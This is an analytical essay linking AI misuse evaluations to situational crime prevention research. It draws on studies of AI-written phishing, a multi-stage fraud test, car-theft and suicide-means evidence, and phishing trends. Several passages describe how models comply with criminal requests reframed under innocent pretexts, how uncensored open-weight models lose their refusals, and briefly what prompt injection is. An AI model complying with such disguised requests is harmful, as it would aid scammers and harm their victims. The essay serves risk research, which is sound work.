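# Estimating misuse risk from AI capabilities using situational crime prevention theory

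## What capability tests measure and what situational crime prevention claims

AI developers try to judge in advance how much harm people will do with their models. Their main tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, which the developer or an independent institute usually runs around the time of release. In criminology, situational crime prevention means reducing specific crimes by changing the immediate circumstances in which people commit them, without trying to change the offender's character. Its researchers have spent fifty years on a similar problem, studying how ease, risk and reward affect the amount of crime. Estimating misuse risk means using capability test results to predict the quantities that criminologists study, such as the number of offences and the losses to victims.

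Research on scam messages illustrates the gap between measuring what AI models can do and predicting how much harm they will cause. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 scam emails written by AI models to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them clicked a link. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one of them secretly an AI agent. Compliance with requests was 46% for the agent and 18% for the human operators. These results indicate that current models can write messages that deceive people, but not how many more people will lose money. Clicking a link doesn't necessarily mean losing money, Heiding and Lermen sent no human-written scams for comparison, and neither experiment could show how many scammers will use AI. *International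 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on over 100 experts, found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime were also too limited to show how much AI adds to overall risk.

### What a capability evaluation does

In the simplest capability tests, testers give a model a fixed set of requests and grade its answers. In *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, counts more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills alone. It also has specialists probe models by hand, because automated tests often miss the full extent of a model's capabilities. Other evaluations involve human participants. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, to measure how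 access to AI affects what lower-skilled attackers can do.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud test from the Institute that illustrates how such tests work. Its requests cover romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and police and policy experts checked them for realism. Each task follows a fraud through six stages: planning, research on the target, falsification, engagement with the victim, evasion of detection and scaling up. The model gets an opening request and a follow-up at each stage, for a total of twelve prompts. One version of the task states the criminal purpose, while another asks for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as a presentation on security.

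A second AI model then grades every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" is how ready the output is for use in an attack. A 1 is a refusal or no response, a 2 is generic information, a 4 is material a criminal could use immediately, and a 6 is a tool that does the work with minimal human direction. "Information access" is how far the answer goes beyond an ordinary web search. Across 14 models and 20,088 graded runs, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 on actionability and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2.

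These scores mix ability with willingness. A model that could write a flawless scam but declines gets a 1, the same as a model that produces nothing. When requests were framed innocently, the highest predicted actionability score (3.26) went to a copy of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model that someone had trained not to refuse. The lowest (1.45) went to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model. The data support the claim that safety training largely determined scores on this test. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, goes further than the data support by concluding that safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk. Experts also estimated the web-search baseline without running searches, and the test covered only text, although much reported AI-related fraud involves synthetic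 images and video. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since been released.

Developers use capability results mainly to decide how much protection a model needs. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company will manage risks as its models improve. The rules are often conditional, so that a company adds protections if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A company can make such a decision from a capability result alone, without estimating how many novices would try. That is part of the appeal of this approach, but it also leaves the size of the risk unknown.

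A safeguard is any measure an AI provider uses to try to prevent misuse. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, check users' identities and ban accounts. They test what users can get out of a model with these measures in place separately from what the model can do. For example, Anthropic reported a capability result when it said that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and a safeguard result when it said that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests.

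Most safeguards work only while the provider runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it outside the developer's control. The developer's filters and account bans then no longer apply, and further training can remove the model's refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 11,000 such "uncensored" models. In the fraud test, 22.5% of the two uncensored models' answers scored 4 or more on actionability, compared with 5.6% across all models tested. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released only four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks.

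### Crime as a product of circumstances

A capability evaluation describes a tool, whereas criminologists once described the person, looking for the sources of crime in poverty, upbringing or personality. In the 1970s, Ronald Clarke and other researchers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began studying the situations in which crimes happen. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a chapter of British criminologist Nick Tilley's textbook *Crime Prevention* (2009), traces this approach to a 1976 Home Office study, *Crime as Opportunity*. One of the study's examples was vandalism on Manchester buses. On buses with only a driver, the back seats upstairs suffered more than twenty times as much damage as the front seats of buses that also had a conductor. The gap was too large to be explained by differences in who sat where, but the difference in supervision could explain it.

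Clarke later formally defined the approach as measures that target highly specific forms of crime, change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make the crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders. Tilley gives the example of a shop that loses whole racks of expensive clothes. If staff hang the garments with the hooks facing alternate ways, a thief can no longer lift off an armful and run. Theft remains possible, as it does under most situational measures, but it takes longer and yields less. Specificity matters for AI too, since "fraud" is too broad a category to analyse in this way, while a romance scam on a dating app is about specific enough. There is a long-running dispute over whether removing opportunities reduces the total amount of crime or only moves it elsewhere.

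Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in the United States in 1979, without reference to the British work. They proposed that a predatory crime happens when three things converge in space and time: a likely offender (many later accounts say "motivated"), a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. This is close to a truism, but it becomes useful when someone asks what makes each element more or less common. After the Second World War, for example, homes held more portable goods that were easy to sell, and more homes were empty during the day because more women took paid jobs, so crime could rise without any change in people's character. A bank can also be a guardian, as well as a police officer. One volunteer who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined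 the transaction.

Felson later added the "intimate handler" to the theory, meaning someone such as a parent whose good opinion the offender wants to keep. Paul Ekblom and Tilley added the offender's own resources, because a person who wants to commit a crime must also have the means. An AI model is one of those resources, and a capability evaluation measures how good a resource it is. The evaluation does not measure the other elements, such as how many people are inclined to commit fraud, how exposed their targets are, and how alert the banks are. Cohen and Felson wrote about crimes of direct contact, whereas an online scammer and a victim never share a place, so anyone who applies the theory to online scams has to loosen the idea of convergence.

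Derek Cornish and Clarke set out the theory's account of how offenders think, the rational choice perspective, in 1986. Tilley calls it a very weak version of rational choice, meaning that it assumes little rationality. Offenders act for a purpose and take some account of effort, risk and reward, but they do not weigh every option beforehand, and the reward can be excitement as easily as money. Because people differ in how much they want the reward, a small increase in effort or risk will deter only those for whom the crime was barely worth it. Cornish later described most crimes as a chain of such decisions, which he called a crime script, and a setback at any step may end the attempt.

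The effort and risk that matter are those the offender perceives. Dummy security cameras have deterred people. By the same logic, a scammer who wrongly believes that a chatbot provider reports suspicious requests to the police has as much reason to stop as one who is right.

Clarke's early lists contained twelve preventive techniques, grouped under effort, risk and reward. By 2003 he and Cornish had 25 techniques in five families.

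| Family | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Entry phones keep strangers out of a block of flats |
| Raise the risk | Better street lighting lets passers-by see what is going on |
| Cut the rewards | Ink tags ruin stolen clothes |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures keep rival football fans apart |
| Remove excuses | Roadside displays show drivers their own speed |

The last two families fit the rational choice perspective less well. Cornish and Clarke include them by treating a provocation as something that makes an offence more satisfying, and a guilty conscience as another drawback of offending. Tilley and others think that moral and emotional cues can act on people directly, without any weighing-up. The disagreement matters little here because AI mainly changes the effort and risk of offending. A model that drafts convincing messages reduces the effort a scam takes,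 and a safeguard restores some of that effort or adds the risk of losing an account.

### Where the two fields met

Misuse risk covers only one of the ways AI can be involved in crime. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas's division into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Misuse risk is about crimes with AI, in which a person chooses the victim and uses the model as a tool. Campedelli wants criminologists to also study AI agents as social actors, and some researchers have begun to do so. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), for example, puts the model in the offender's place and tests whether a note about a human auditor makes it take fewer shortcuts. That research is separate from the study of misuse risk, and a model's response to an auditor can't be used to predict how a human scammer will respond to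 a safeguard.

Crime researchers were thinking about AI as a criminal tool before chatbots came into wide use. In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London helped to organise a two-day workshop for 31 people from universities, companies, police and government. Working in small groups, they rated possible AI crimes on four dimensions: harm, profit to the criminal, achievability, and how hard the crime would be to defeat. The organisers averaged and standardised the ratings and gave each of 18 crimes a combined score:

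severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

Because the ranking uses the smaller of the two sums, a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging. In the ranking, published in 2020, audio and video impersonation came first, and tailored phishing was among the six crimes of greatest concern. The exercise is now mostly of historical interest. It recorded informed guesses about technology that had yet to arrive, and each group had to spread its crimes over a fixed bell-shaped grid, so the results rank crimes by concern without estimating how often they would happen.

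On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a standing criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the department that had published *Crime as Opportunity* (press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). The team's work covers risk modelling, technical research and interventions, according to the institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* With the Home Office and police, it maps how criminals might use AI to find where a model adds to what the internet or the dark web already offers. It also tests whether models comply with criminal requests and tells developers about gaps in the models' refusals.

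The AI Security Institute has acknowledged gaps in its knowledge, including which crimes AI is most likely to scale up. It has also acknowledged that its first tests in this area used single text requests and measured only compliance. It planned to compare the help that models give with what people can do using internet search, and to analyse data on how criminals phrase their requests. The fraud test by Mai and colleagues went further than those first tests by using twelve-prompt sequences. It also drew a little on criminology, since two of the sources for its six stages are crime-script studies. Few studies connect AI testing and criminology more closely. Most of the evidence on how offenders respond to obstacles still comes from burglary, car theft and other crimes that don't involve AI.

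## Does opportunity cause crime or only steer it?

In situational crime prevention, opportunity means the circumstances that make a particular crime possible and worthwhile for a particular person at a particular time. Few people doubt that it affects crime, but they disagree about how. On the steering view, people will commit a roughly fixed amount of crime, and opportunity only affects where, when and how they commit it. On the causal view, opportunity also changes the total. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief. Really? And So What?* (2012), Clarke explained that blocking an offence in one place produces another somewhere else if opportunity only steers crime, but prevents some offences altogether if opportunity is a cause. On either view, a more capable AI model changes the tools fraudsters use, but only the causal view implies that it also changes how much fraud there is.

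In *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), Clarke and his colleagues did not claim that opportunity causes crime. Their bus study showed only which seats vandals chose to damage. Clarke later attributed their caution to "a mixture of conceptual confusion and timidity". Edwin Sutherland, the sociologist often called the father of criminology, had written in 1947 that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important thing a situation did. The social scientist Barbara Wootton had argued that the search for causes never ends, because every cause has an earlier cause. Clarke did not say in print that opportunity causes crime until 1998, in work with Felson.

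### The argument for a causal role

Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a short report for the Home Office, argued roughly as follows:

1. Behaviour comes from a person and a setting together, so a criminal inclination does not produce a crime by itself.
2. Nobody can commit a crime without overcoming its physical requirements. Opportunity is therefore a necessary condition of crime. No particular upbringing or personality is, since many people from broken homes never offend and many from comfortable ones do.
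3. Easy opportunities tempt people. A shop that makes shoplifting easy gets more thieves, and each thief steals more efficiently.
4. People whose crime is blocked will switch to another only if the benefits of switching outweigh the costs, and often they don't.
5. Removing an opportunity therefore lowers the total amount of crime and, by the same reasoning, adding one raises it.

Felson and Clarke concluded from the second step that opportunity has as much claim as anything to be a "root cause" of crime. But the fact that crime requires opportunity doesn't settle whether opportunity causes crime or only steers it. Every theft requires something to steal, and that would be true even if thwarted thieves always found another target. Some criminologists have dismissed the whole principle as a platitude for this sort of reason. The argument depends on the third and fourth steps, which are claims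 about how people behave.

The third has some experimental support. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins, and only a few children resisted every temptation. Later researchers dropped stamped, addressed letters in the street and found that people were less likely to post the ones containing money. These experiments suggest that ordinary people respond to temptation, although Clarke himself thought it a considerable stretch to generalise from children's cheating to crime.

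Clarke also cited British survey data on parked cars. For the same time parked, a car in a public car park was 11 times as likely to be stolen as one in the owner's driveway, and 225 times as likely as one in the owner's garage. He took this as strong evidence that opportunity causes crime, but a thief already set on stealing a car would also go to the car park. To tell the two views apart, researchers need cases in which an opportunity disappeared and someone measured how the total number of crimes changed.

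### Domestic gas and suicide

Clarke and Pat Mayhew, a Home Office colleague, found such a case outside crime in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988). They examined suicide in England and Wales while the gas industry was removing carbon monoxide from the domestic supply. The industry changed the gas to save money, not in response to the suicide rate. Annual suicides fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide continued to increase in most other European countries. Gas accounted for about 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

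Clarke and Mayhew reasoned that if removing one means of suicide lowers the total number of suicides, removing an opportunity for crime should also lower total crime. People generally think of suicide as the result of strong inner motives, and most crime seems less deeply motivated.

The size of the effect depends on which years are compared. In the yearly totals that Felson and Clarke reprint for 1958 to 1977, suicides peaked in 1963 and were lowest in 1975. Between those two years, suicides by gas fell by 2,345 and suicides by all other methods rose by 324, offsetting about 14% of the fall, and total suicides fell by 35%. From 1958 to 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and others rose by 1,275, offsetting 48% of the fall, and the total fell by 26%. We can't tell from these figures how many people switched methods, because suicides by other methods might have risen anyway, but the figures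 make it hard to claim that nobody did.

Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, later re-analysed the decline, adjusting for the age of the population and looking at men and women separately. They attributed the decline only partly to the change in the gas supply. Suicides by gas fell among men and women of all ages, but they found that a rise in one other method partly offset the fall among women and younger men. Among older men the rise was modest.

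Scotland and the Netherlands also detoxified their gas, but their overall suicide rates didn't fall in the same way. In *Crime as Opportunity*, a follow-up to the 1976 report of the same title, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) argued that suicide was becoming more common in both countries for other reasons, which masked the effect of the safer gas. They acknowledged that their data could not rule out the possibility that people had switched methods. The psychologist David Lester reran both comparisons with regression analysis. In *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, he reports that use of other methods rose in the Netherlands as the gas became safer, which suggests substitution, but he finds no apparent substitution in Scotland.

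The view that opportunity only steers behavior fits England and Wales badly, and the view that it causes behavior, with no substitution, doesn't fit the Netherlands. The inference from suicide to crime is also weaker than Clarke and Mayhew suggested, because whether a person switches depends on more than the strength of their motive. A fraudster wants money, which many crimes can supply, and can try again the next day using what he learned.

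### Steering locks

Car theft offers a more direct test, because West Germany and Britain introduced steering locks in different ways. A steering lock stops a thief from driving a car away without the key. West Germany required the locks on new vehicles from July 1961, and on every car and every motorcycle capable of 25 km/h by the end of June 1962. British manufacturers agreed to fit them only to new cars, starting with new models in 1970 and extending to all new cars in 1971.

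*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that motor vehicle thefts in West Germany were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. The 1976 Home Office report had given a fall of 63%, but the German police had included motorcycles in the earlier count and left them out of the later one. By 1970 thefts were back to their old level, and by 1980 they had doubled. But the number of vehicles was also growing very fast. Thefts per registered vehicle fell for six years and then stayed level through the 1970s.

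In Britain the new cars were much safer from theft, but the total number of thefts didn't fall. New cars went from 20.9% of stolen vehicles in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, while the risk to older cars nearly doubled and total vehicle thefts rose by 42%. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, an account of the original British research, concluded that owners would get the real benefit only if every car got a lock at the same time.

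Supporters of both views cited these results as support. Clarke saw no conflict between the British and German results, because only the British thieves had an easy alternative. This seems right. The same device can steer crime or reduce it, depending on how many unprotected targets remain.

The British locks may have reduced theft later, as old cars without them left the roads. Webb found that the rate of vehicle theft grew little in the 1980s, while thefts of property from inside vehicles roughly doubled. A growing share of stolen cars were never recovered, which suggests that joyriding had declined and that professional thieves (or insurance fraudsters) accounted for a larger share of the remaining cases.

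German thieves had an alternative too, since locks did little to protect mopeds and motorcycles. By 1980 mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of vehicle thefts, and Webb thought some car thieves had moved to them. That year Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without a helmet, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, now stood out. According to Felson and Clarke, motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts rose at first but ended lower than they had started. This is better evidence than the locks that opportunity causes crime, because thieves could still have stolen cars and bicycles instead.

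### Engine immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser prevents the engine from starting without the right key. The European Union made it compulsory in all new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers began fitting it as standard a few years earlier. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this sudden change to estimate how much theft the device prevented.

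A simple comparison of cars with and without immobilisers would mislead, because protected cars are newer and thieves treat new and old cars differently. Van Ours and Vollaard instead took 24 car models that became protected at different times between 1995 and 1998. They calculated a theft rate for each model, at each age, in each year from 1995 to 2008, which gave 3,597 observations. Their main equation was, in words:

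ln(theft rate) = β × immobiliser + effects of calendar year, car's age, model and year of manufacture + error

The coefficient β, which measures the immobiliser's effect after the other effects are removed, was −0.72. A second regression included a term for unprotected cars in the years when protected cars of the same model were already on the market, to test whether thieves had turned to the older cars. The coefficient was then −0.46 for protected cars and +0.26 for unprotected cars.

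The working paper treats these figures as percentages, reporting that protection cut theft by 72%, or 46% after allowing for displacement, and that theft of older cars rose by 26%. In a logarithmic model, coefficients approximate percentage changes only when they are small. Exact conversion gives reductions of about 51% and 37%, and a rise of about 30%. The estimate for older cars is also imprecise, and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), puts the reduction at 40% after allowing for displacement. Preventing one theft meant fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros in total.

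Immobilisers worked best on cheap cars. In the 2013 analysis the coefficients were around −0.7 for the two cheapest classes and −0.3 for mid-range cars. For executive cars it was −0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Police investigators said that joyriders and people who needed a lift home tended to take cheap cars, while professionals stole expensive ones for resale. Thieves took about ten years to find a practical way of disabling immobilisers, and the method required preparation and technical knowledge. Motorcycle theft was falling throughout the period, so car thieves don't seem to have moved to motorcycles in large numbers, although van Ours and Vollaard did not test this formally.

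Other countries' experience is broadly consistent with the Dutch result. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a Home Office study of seven nations, estimated when half of each nation's vehicles had immobilisers. In the five years before that point, vehicle theft rose in two nations and fell in the others by 2% to 33%. In the five years after, it fell in all seven, by 34% to 46%. Australian theft kept rising until 2001, probably because thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars to steal. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that in the United States, theft of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched control group.

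However, immobilisers can't account for the whole fall in car theft. In England and Wales, theft began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had one. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attributed between a quarter and a half of the total decline to immobilisers.

### Objections to the causal view

Critics of the 1976 report accused it of ignoring the root causes of crime, such as deprivation and poor parenting. Felson and Clarke replied that the earliest and most remote causes are not necessarily the most important, and that immediate ones are often more powerful. Paul Ekblom's distinction between near and far causes also helped Clarke get past Wootton's endless chain of causes, since a cause close to the event can matter whatever caused it in turn. These arguments are a good defence of studying opportunity, but they do not show that opportunity outweighs everything else, and the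 history of crime gives the critics some support.

Forecasts of crime based on opportunity alone may get even the direction of the trend wrong. Manuel Eisner, whose work Morgan and colleagues discuss, has pointed out that disposable income, cities and leisure time all grew between 1840 and 1950, yet homicide, violence and some property crime fell. Opportunity theorists had used the same trends to explain why crime rose after the war. Crime also fell sharply from the 1990s, although people did not own fewer goods or go out less. Some opportunity theorists now credit better security for the recent fall, an idea set out in *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis*, but Morgan and colleagues found mixed support for it.

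A change in English licensing law seems to have steered crime without causing more of it. From November 2005, pubs and bars in England and Wales could apply to sell alcohol around the clock, and many people expected more violence. An evaluation found essentially no change in the overall number of offences, though a small amount of violence moved from earlier in the evening to the early hours. One possible reason is that few premises extended their hours by much, so the law created little new opportunity in practice.

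A second group of sceptics holds that a committed offender will always find a way. Felson and Clarke call this the assumption that "bad will out", and they identify several versions of it: that the urge to offend builds until it is released, that it overcomes any barrier, or that professional criminals and addicts need a certain income from crime. They answer mostly with examples. A casual shoplifter who meets new security at one supermarket is unlikely to start robbing pensioners of their groceries. Addicts use less, or use different drugs, when supplies are short, and bank robbers sometimes have to live on less, as other people do.

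Evaluations of many preventive measures have found that displacement is usually partial, which supports this reply for offenders as a group, though the reply doesn't hold for every one of them. Morgan and colleagues found that some of the remaining car thieves turned to burgling houses for car keys or robbing drivers, which do more harm than hot-wiring an empty car. A barrier can reduce the number of crimes but make some of the remaining ones worse.

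Richard Wortley, an environmental criminologist, argued in 1997 and 2001 that situations can create the motive to offend as well as offer opportunities to people who already have one. In a crowded pub where young men jostle each other, for example, someone who came in wanting only a drink may start a fight. Cornish and Clarke responded to this criticism by adding the measures against provocation to their 2003 list, but they kept the idea that offenders make choices.

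Wortley's point is a problem for a theory that takes the offender's motive as given, but it makes the view that opportunity only steers crime even less plausible, because if situations produce motives, there is no fixed amount of criminal intention to steer. Clarke has since claimed that easy opportunities can draw in people with no previous disposition to offend, though he admits that the evidence for this and most of his other broad claims needs strengthening.

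The claim that opportunity causes crime is hardest to defend for crimes that don't seem to be committed for gain. Felson and Clarke argue that even in expressive violence the attacker makes a decision, for example to save face after an insult, and that weapons and bystanders affect that decision. They use the availability of handguns to explain why homicide, but not burglary or car theft, is much more common in the United States than in Britain. But a comparison of two countries leaves many other explanations possible. Lester's review of his own group's studies found clearer evidence that restricting access to lethal means prevents suicide than that it prevents homicide.

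For ideological crime, Clarke cites analyses of suicide bombing as a sign that situational prevention can apply to any crime, however determined the offender. Breaking an attack into steps may well show where to block it, but it doesn't show that blocking it reduces the number of attacks, especially since terrorists may switch methods. The view that opportunity causes crime remains mostly an extrapolation for people who want a particular outcome badly enough to plan for months.

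### When the causal view should hold for AI misuse

Applying these findings to AI is an inference. For AI to increase crime, it must at least make a crime substantially easier than the next-best method does. If a scammer can already get equally persuasive messages from a template or a hired writer, switching to a better chatbot will leave victims' losses roughly the same.

The effect of opportunity also depends on who commits the crime. Steering locks and immobilisers mainly stopped people for whom stealing a car was barely worth the trouble. Changes in AI capabilities or safeguards should have the most effect on crimes that involve many such people. They should have less effect where a few organised groups do most of the harm, because these groups can pay for alternatives and spread the cost over thousands of victims.

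For AI to increase crime, or a safeguard to reduce it, the step it makes easier or harder has to be one that offenders can't skip. A car thief normally has to drive the car away, so security can target that one step. Morgan and colleagues found less clear evidence that security reduced thefts from inside vehicles, which a thief can get into in several ways. A safeguard that stops a model from writing a scam email will do little if the offender can get the same email by describing it as a marketing exercise.

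West Germany and Britain differed in coverage, and open-weight models without safeguards are in some ways like Britain's older cars. The comparison probably understates the problem for AI, because the old cars were gradually scrapped, whereas a model never wears out and any number of offenders can copy it. The proportion of models with safeguards is therefore a poor guide to the total amount of crime. That depends more on how good the best unprotected model is and how much trouble it takes to use. If that model lags far behind the protected ones on the task in question, safeguards can still prevent crime until it catches up.

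Finally, a model's ability to help with a crime can increase total crime only if potential offenders know about it, trust it and bother to use it. Most of the evidence that opportunity causes crime comes from removing opportunities, whereas a new AI model adds one. Felson and Clarke assume that adding opportunities increases crime as much as removing them reduces it, but the licensing law suggests that this may not be true.

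## Why a capability score is not a rate of misuse

Suppose a test shows that an AI model can do some harmful task X, such as writing a convincing scam email. To conclude that the model will increase the harm from scams, one has to assume five more things:

1. Offenders can obtain the model and get it to do X for them.
2. They know that it can do X.
3. They prefer it to the methods they already have.
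4. The step that X improves is holding them back.
5. Defenders do not cancel out the gain.

Each of the five assumptions can be true of some offenders and false of others, so the amount of extra harm depends on how many offenders satisfy all five.

### Hazard, frequency and consequence

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) develops this kind of objection into a method for judging the risk from large language models (LLMs). Risk assessors usually identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. When they choose a capability to test, they have identified a hazard. The test result helps them estimate the frequency, because offenders are more likely to use a tool that works reliably. But the frequency also depends on whether offenders adopt the tool, and the test measures neither adoption nor consequences.

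Lukošiūtė and Swanda proposed four factors that affect adoption and three that affect impact. They applied the factors to phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, and to chatbots that answer hackers' technical questions.

| Factor | Bears on | AI-written phishing emails | Chatbot as hacking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Adoption | Automates the writing | No large saving |
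| Larger scale | Adoption | Suits mass mailing | No dramatic increase |
| Accessibility | Adoption | Needs little skill | Speeds up learning, but novices still can't carry out a whole attack |
| Evasion of defences | Adoption | Possibly better, because the text is more fluent | No change |
| Type of attacker | Impact | From opportunists to states | Broad, including advanced groups |
| Novelty | Impact | None, since people can write such emails | Mostly speeds up known techniques |
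| Wider pool of attackers | Impact | Little, since the rest of the operation takes expertise | Little, since users need technical knowledge |

For the hacking assistant, the paper also reports its own test, which used 100 requests for help with common attack techniques, phrased as a working programmer might phrase them, with no mention of a criminal purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of them. They complied 64% to 81% of the time when the request stated the malicious intent, and only 8% to 34% of the time on a set of blunt requests from an existing benchmark. Their answers to the neutral requests were correct 33% to 55% of the time.

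Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger moderate, although those scores alone might suggest it was high, because the assistant saved attackers little money and didn't let many new people attack. Their rating is reasonable for the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, but it rests on judgement, since they did not estimate how many attackers would use a chatbot or how much damage those attackers would do. They also said that the rating could change if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate, or if AI could automate the later stages of a ransomware attack.

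Lukošiūtė and Swanda's phishing example is harder to reconcile with the method. All four adoption factors suggested that criminals would take up AI-written emails, yet they reported that few criminals seemed to have done so. They proposed that either writing was not what limited phishing or researchers had been testing the wrong skill.

### Access and knowledge

For everyday crimes, it is fairly safe to assume that offenders can obtain a suitable model. The compliance figures above show how often models comply when a request is phrased innocently, and offenders can also use uncensored open-weight models. The assumption is weakest for a model that its developer has tested but not released. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that withholding a model protects against misuse only as long as nobody steals it, and that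 experts think a determined state could.

Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to misuse when the use takes skill. Anyone who has tried a chatbot knows that it can write an email, but the hacking agents of 2024 often needed custom software around the model, called scaffolding, that took great skill to build. A high score for such an agent showed what experts could get out of the model. Most offenders would have got much less until someone turned the method into a product that was easy to use.

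### Why offenders may keep their old methods

An offender can have access to a better tool and still have no use for it. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives an economic explanation for why scam emails tell stories that most people find laughable. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but talking to the people who reply takes time, which is mostly wasted if they never pay. A ridiculous story puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay.

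As an invented example, suppose each reply costs the scammer $20 in time and each victim pays $2,000. A plausible story that draws 1,000 replies and 5 victims brings in $10,000 but costs $20,000, so the scammer loses $10,000. An absurd story that draws only 100 replies and 4 victims brings in $8,000 and costs $2,000, for a profit of $6,000. Herley's model also implies that if a tenth as many people are susceptible, the scammer may profitably find only a thousandth as many victims.

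If Herley is right, tests that reward convincing prose measure the wrong skill for this type of scam. But his argument depends on the cost of handling replies, which AI can also reduce. If a chatbot handles each reply for 50 cents, the plausible story in the example makes a profit of $9,500 and the absurd one $7,950, so the scammer should switch to the plausible story. The AI agent that Gressel and colleagues tested could already keep a conversation going for a week. Herley's reasoning also applies poorly to spear phishing, in which the attacker picks the victim beforehand and tailors the message.

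Attackers seem to tailor their phishing emails less than they could. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a test in which AI models wrote emails using details from people's public social media posts. AI judges scored these emails 75% to 92% for personalisation, compared with 8.6% for real spear-phishing emails from an industry collection. The gap could mean that attackers haven't yet adopted a powerful method, or that they make enough money without it, but the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

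Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main precedent for an unused capability is the adversarial example, an input, such as a photograph, with small changes that cause a machine-learning model to misread it. Researchers typically find these changes by computing gradients, which measure how each change to the input would alter the model's output. A 2013 paper that drew attention to the problem has more than 18,000 citations, and later work showed attacks that could fool self-driving cars and malware detectors. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the gradient method to cause harm in a working system. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had already complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on defences mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern.

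The best evidence about what attackers did instead comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained about 9,000 web pages from a single month that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset they examined closely, phishers had used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers use the easiest method that works.

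This precedent shows that a capability can go unused for years after researchers demonstrate it, but it doesn't show that chatbots' capabilities for misuse will go unused. Gradient attacks usually require expertise and inside knowledge of the target model, whereas using a chatbot requires neither. A successful adversarial attack might also look like an ordinary error and never be recorded in a database, and Apruzzese and colleagues said they could not yet prove their claim. Criminals have also found simpler ways to attack AI systems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads, has already compromised real systems.

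### What happened to phishing

Phishing offers a rough test of whether the step that AI improves was holding offenders back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected attacks to jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 if writing had been the obstacle. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing complaints in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing websites. Its count dropped suddenly in spring 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain service, and then remained stable into 2024.

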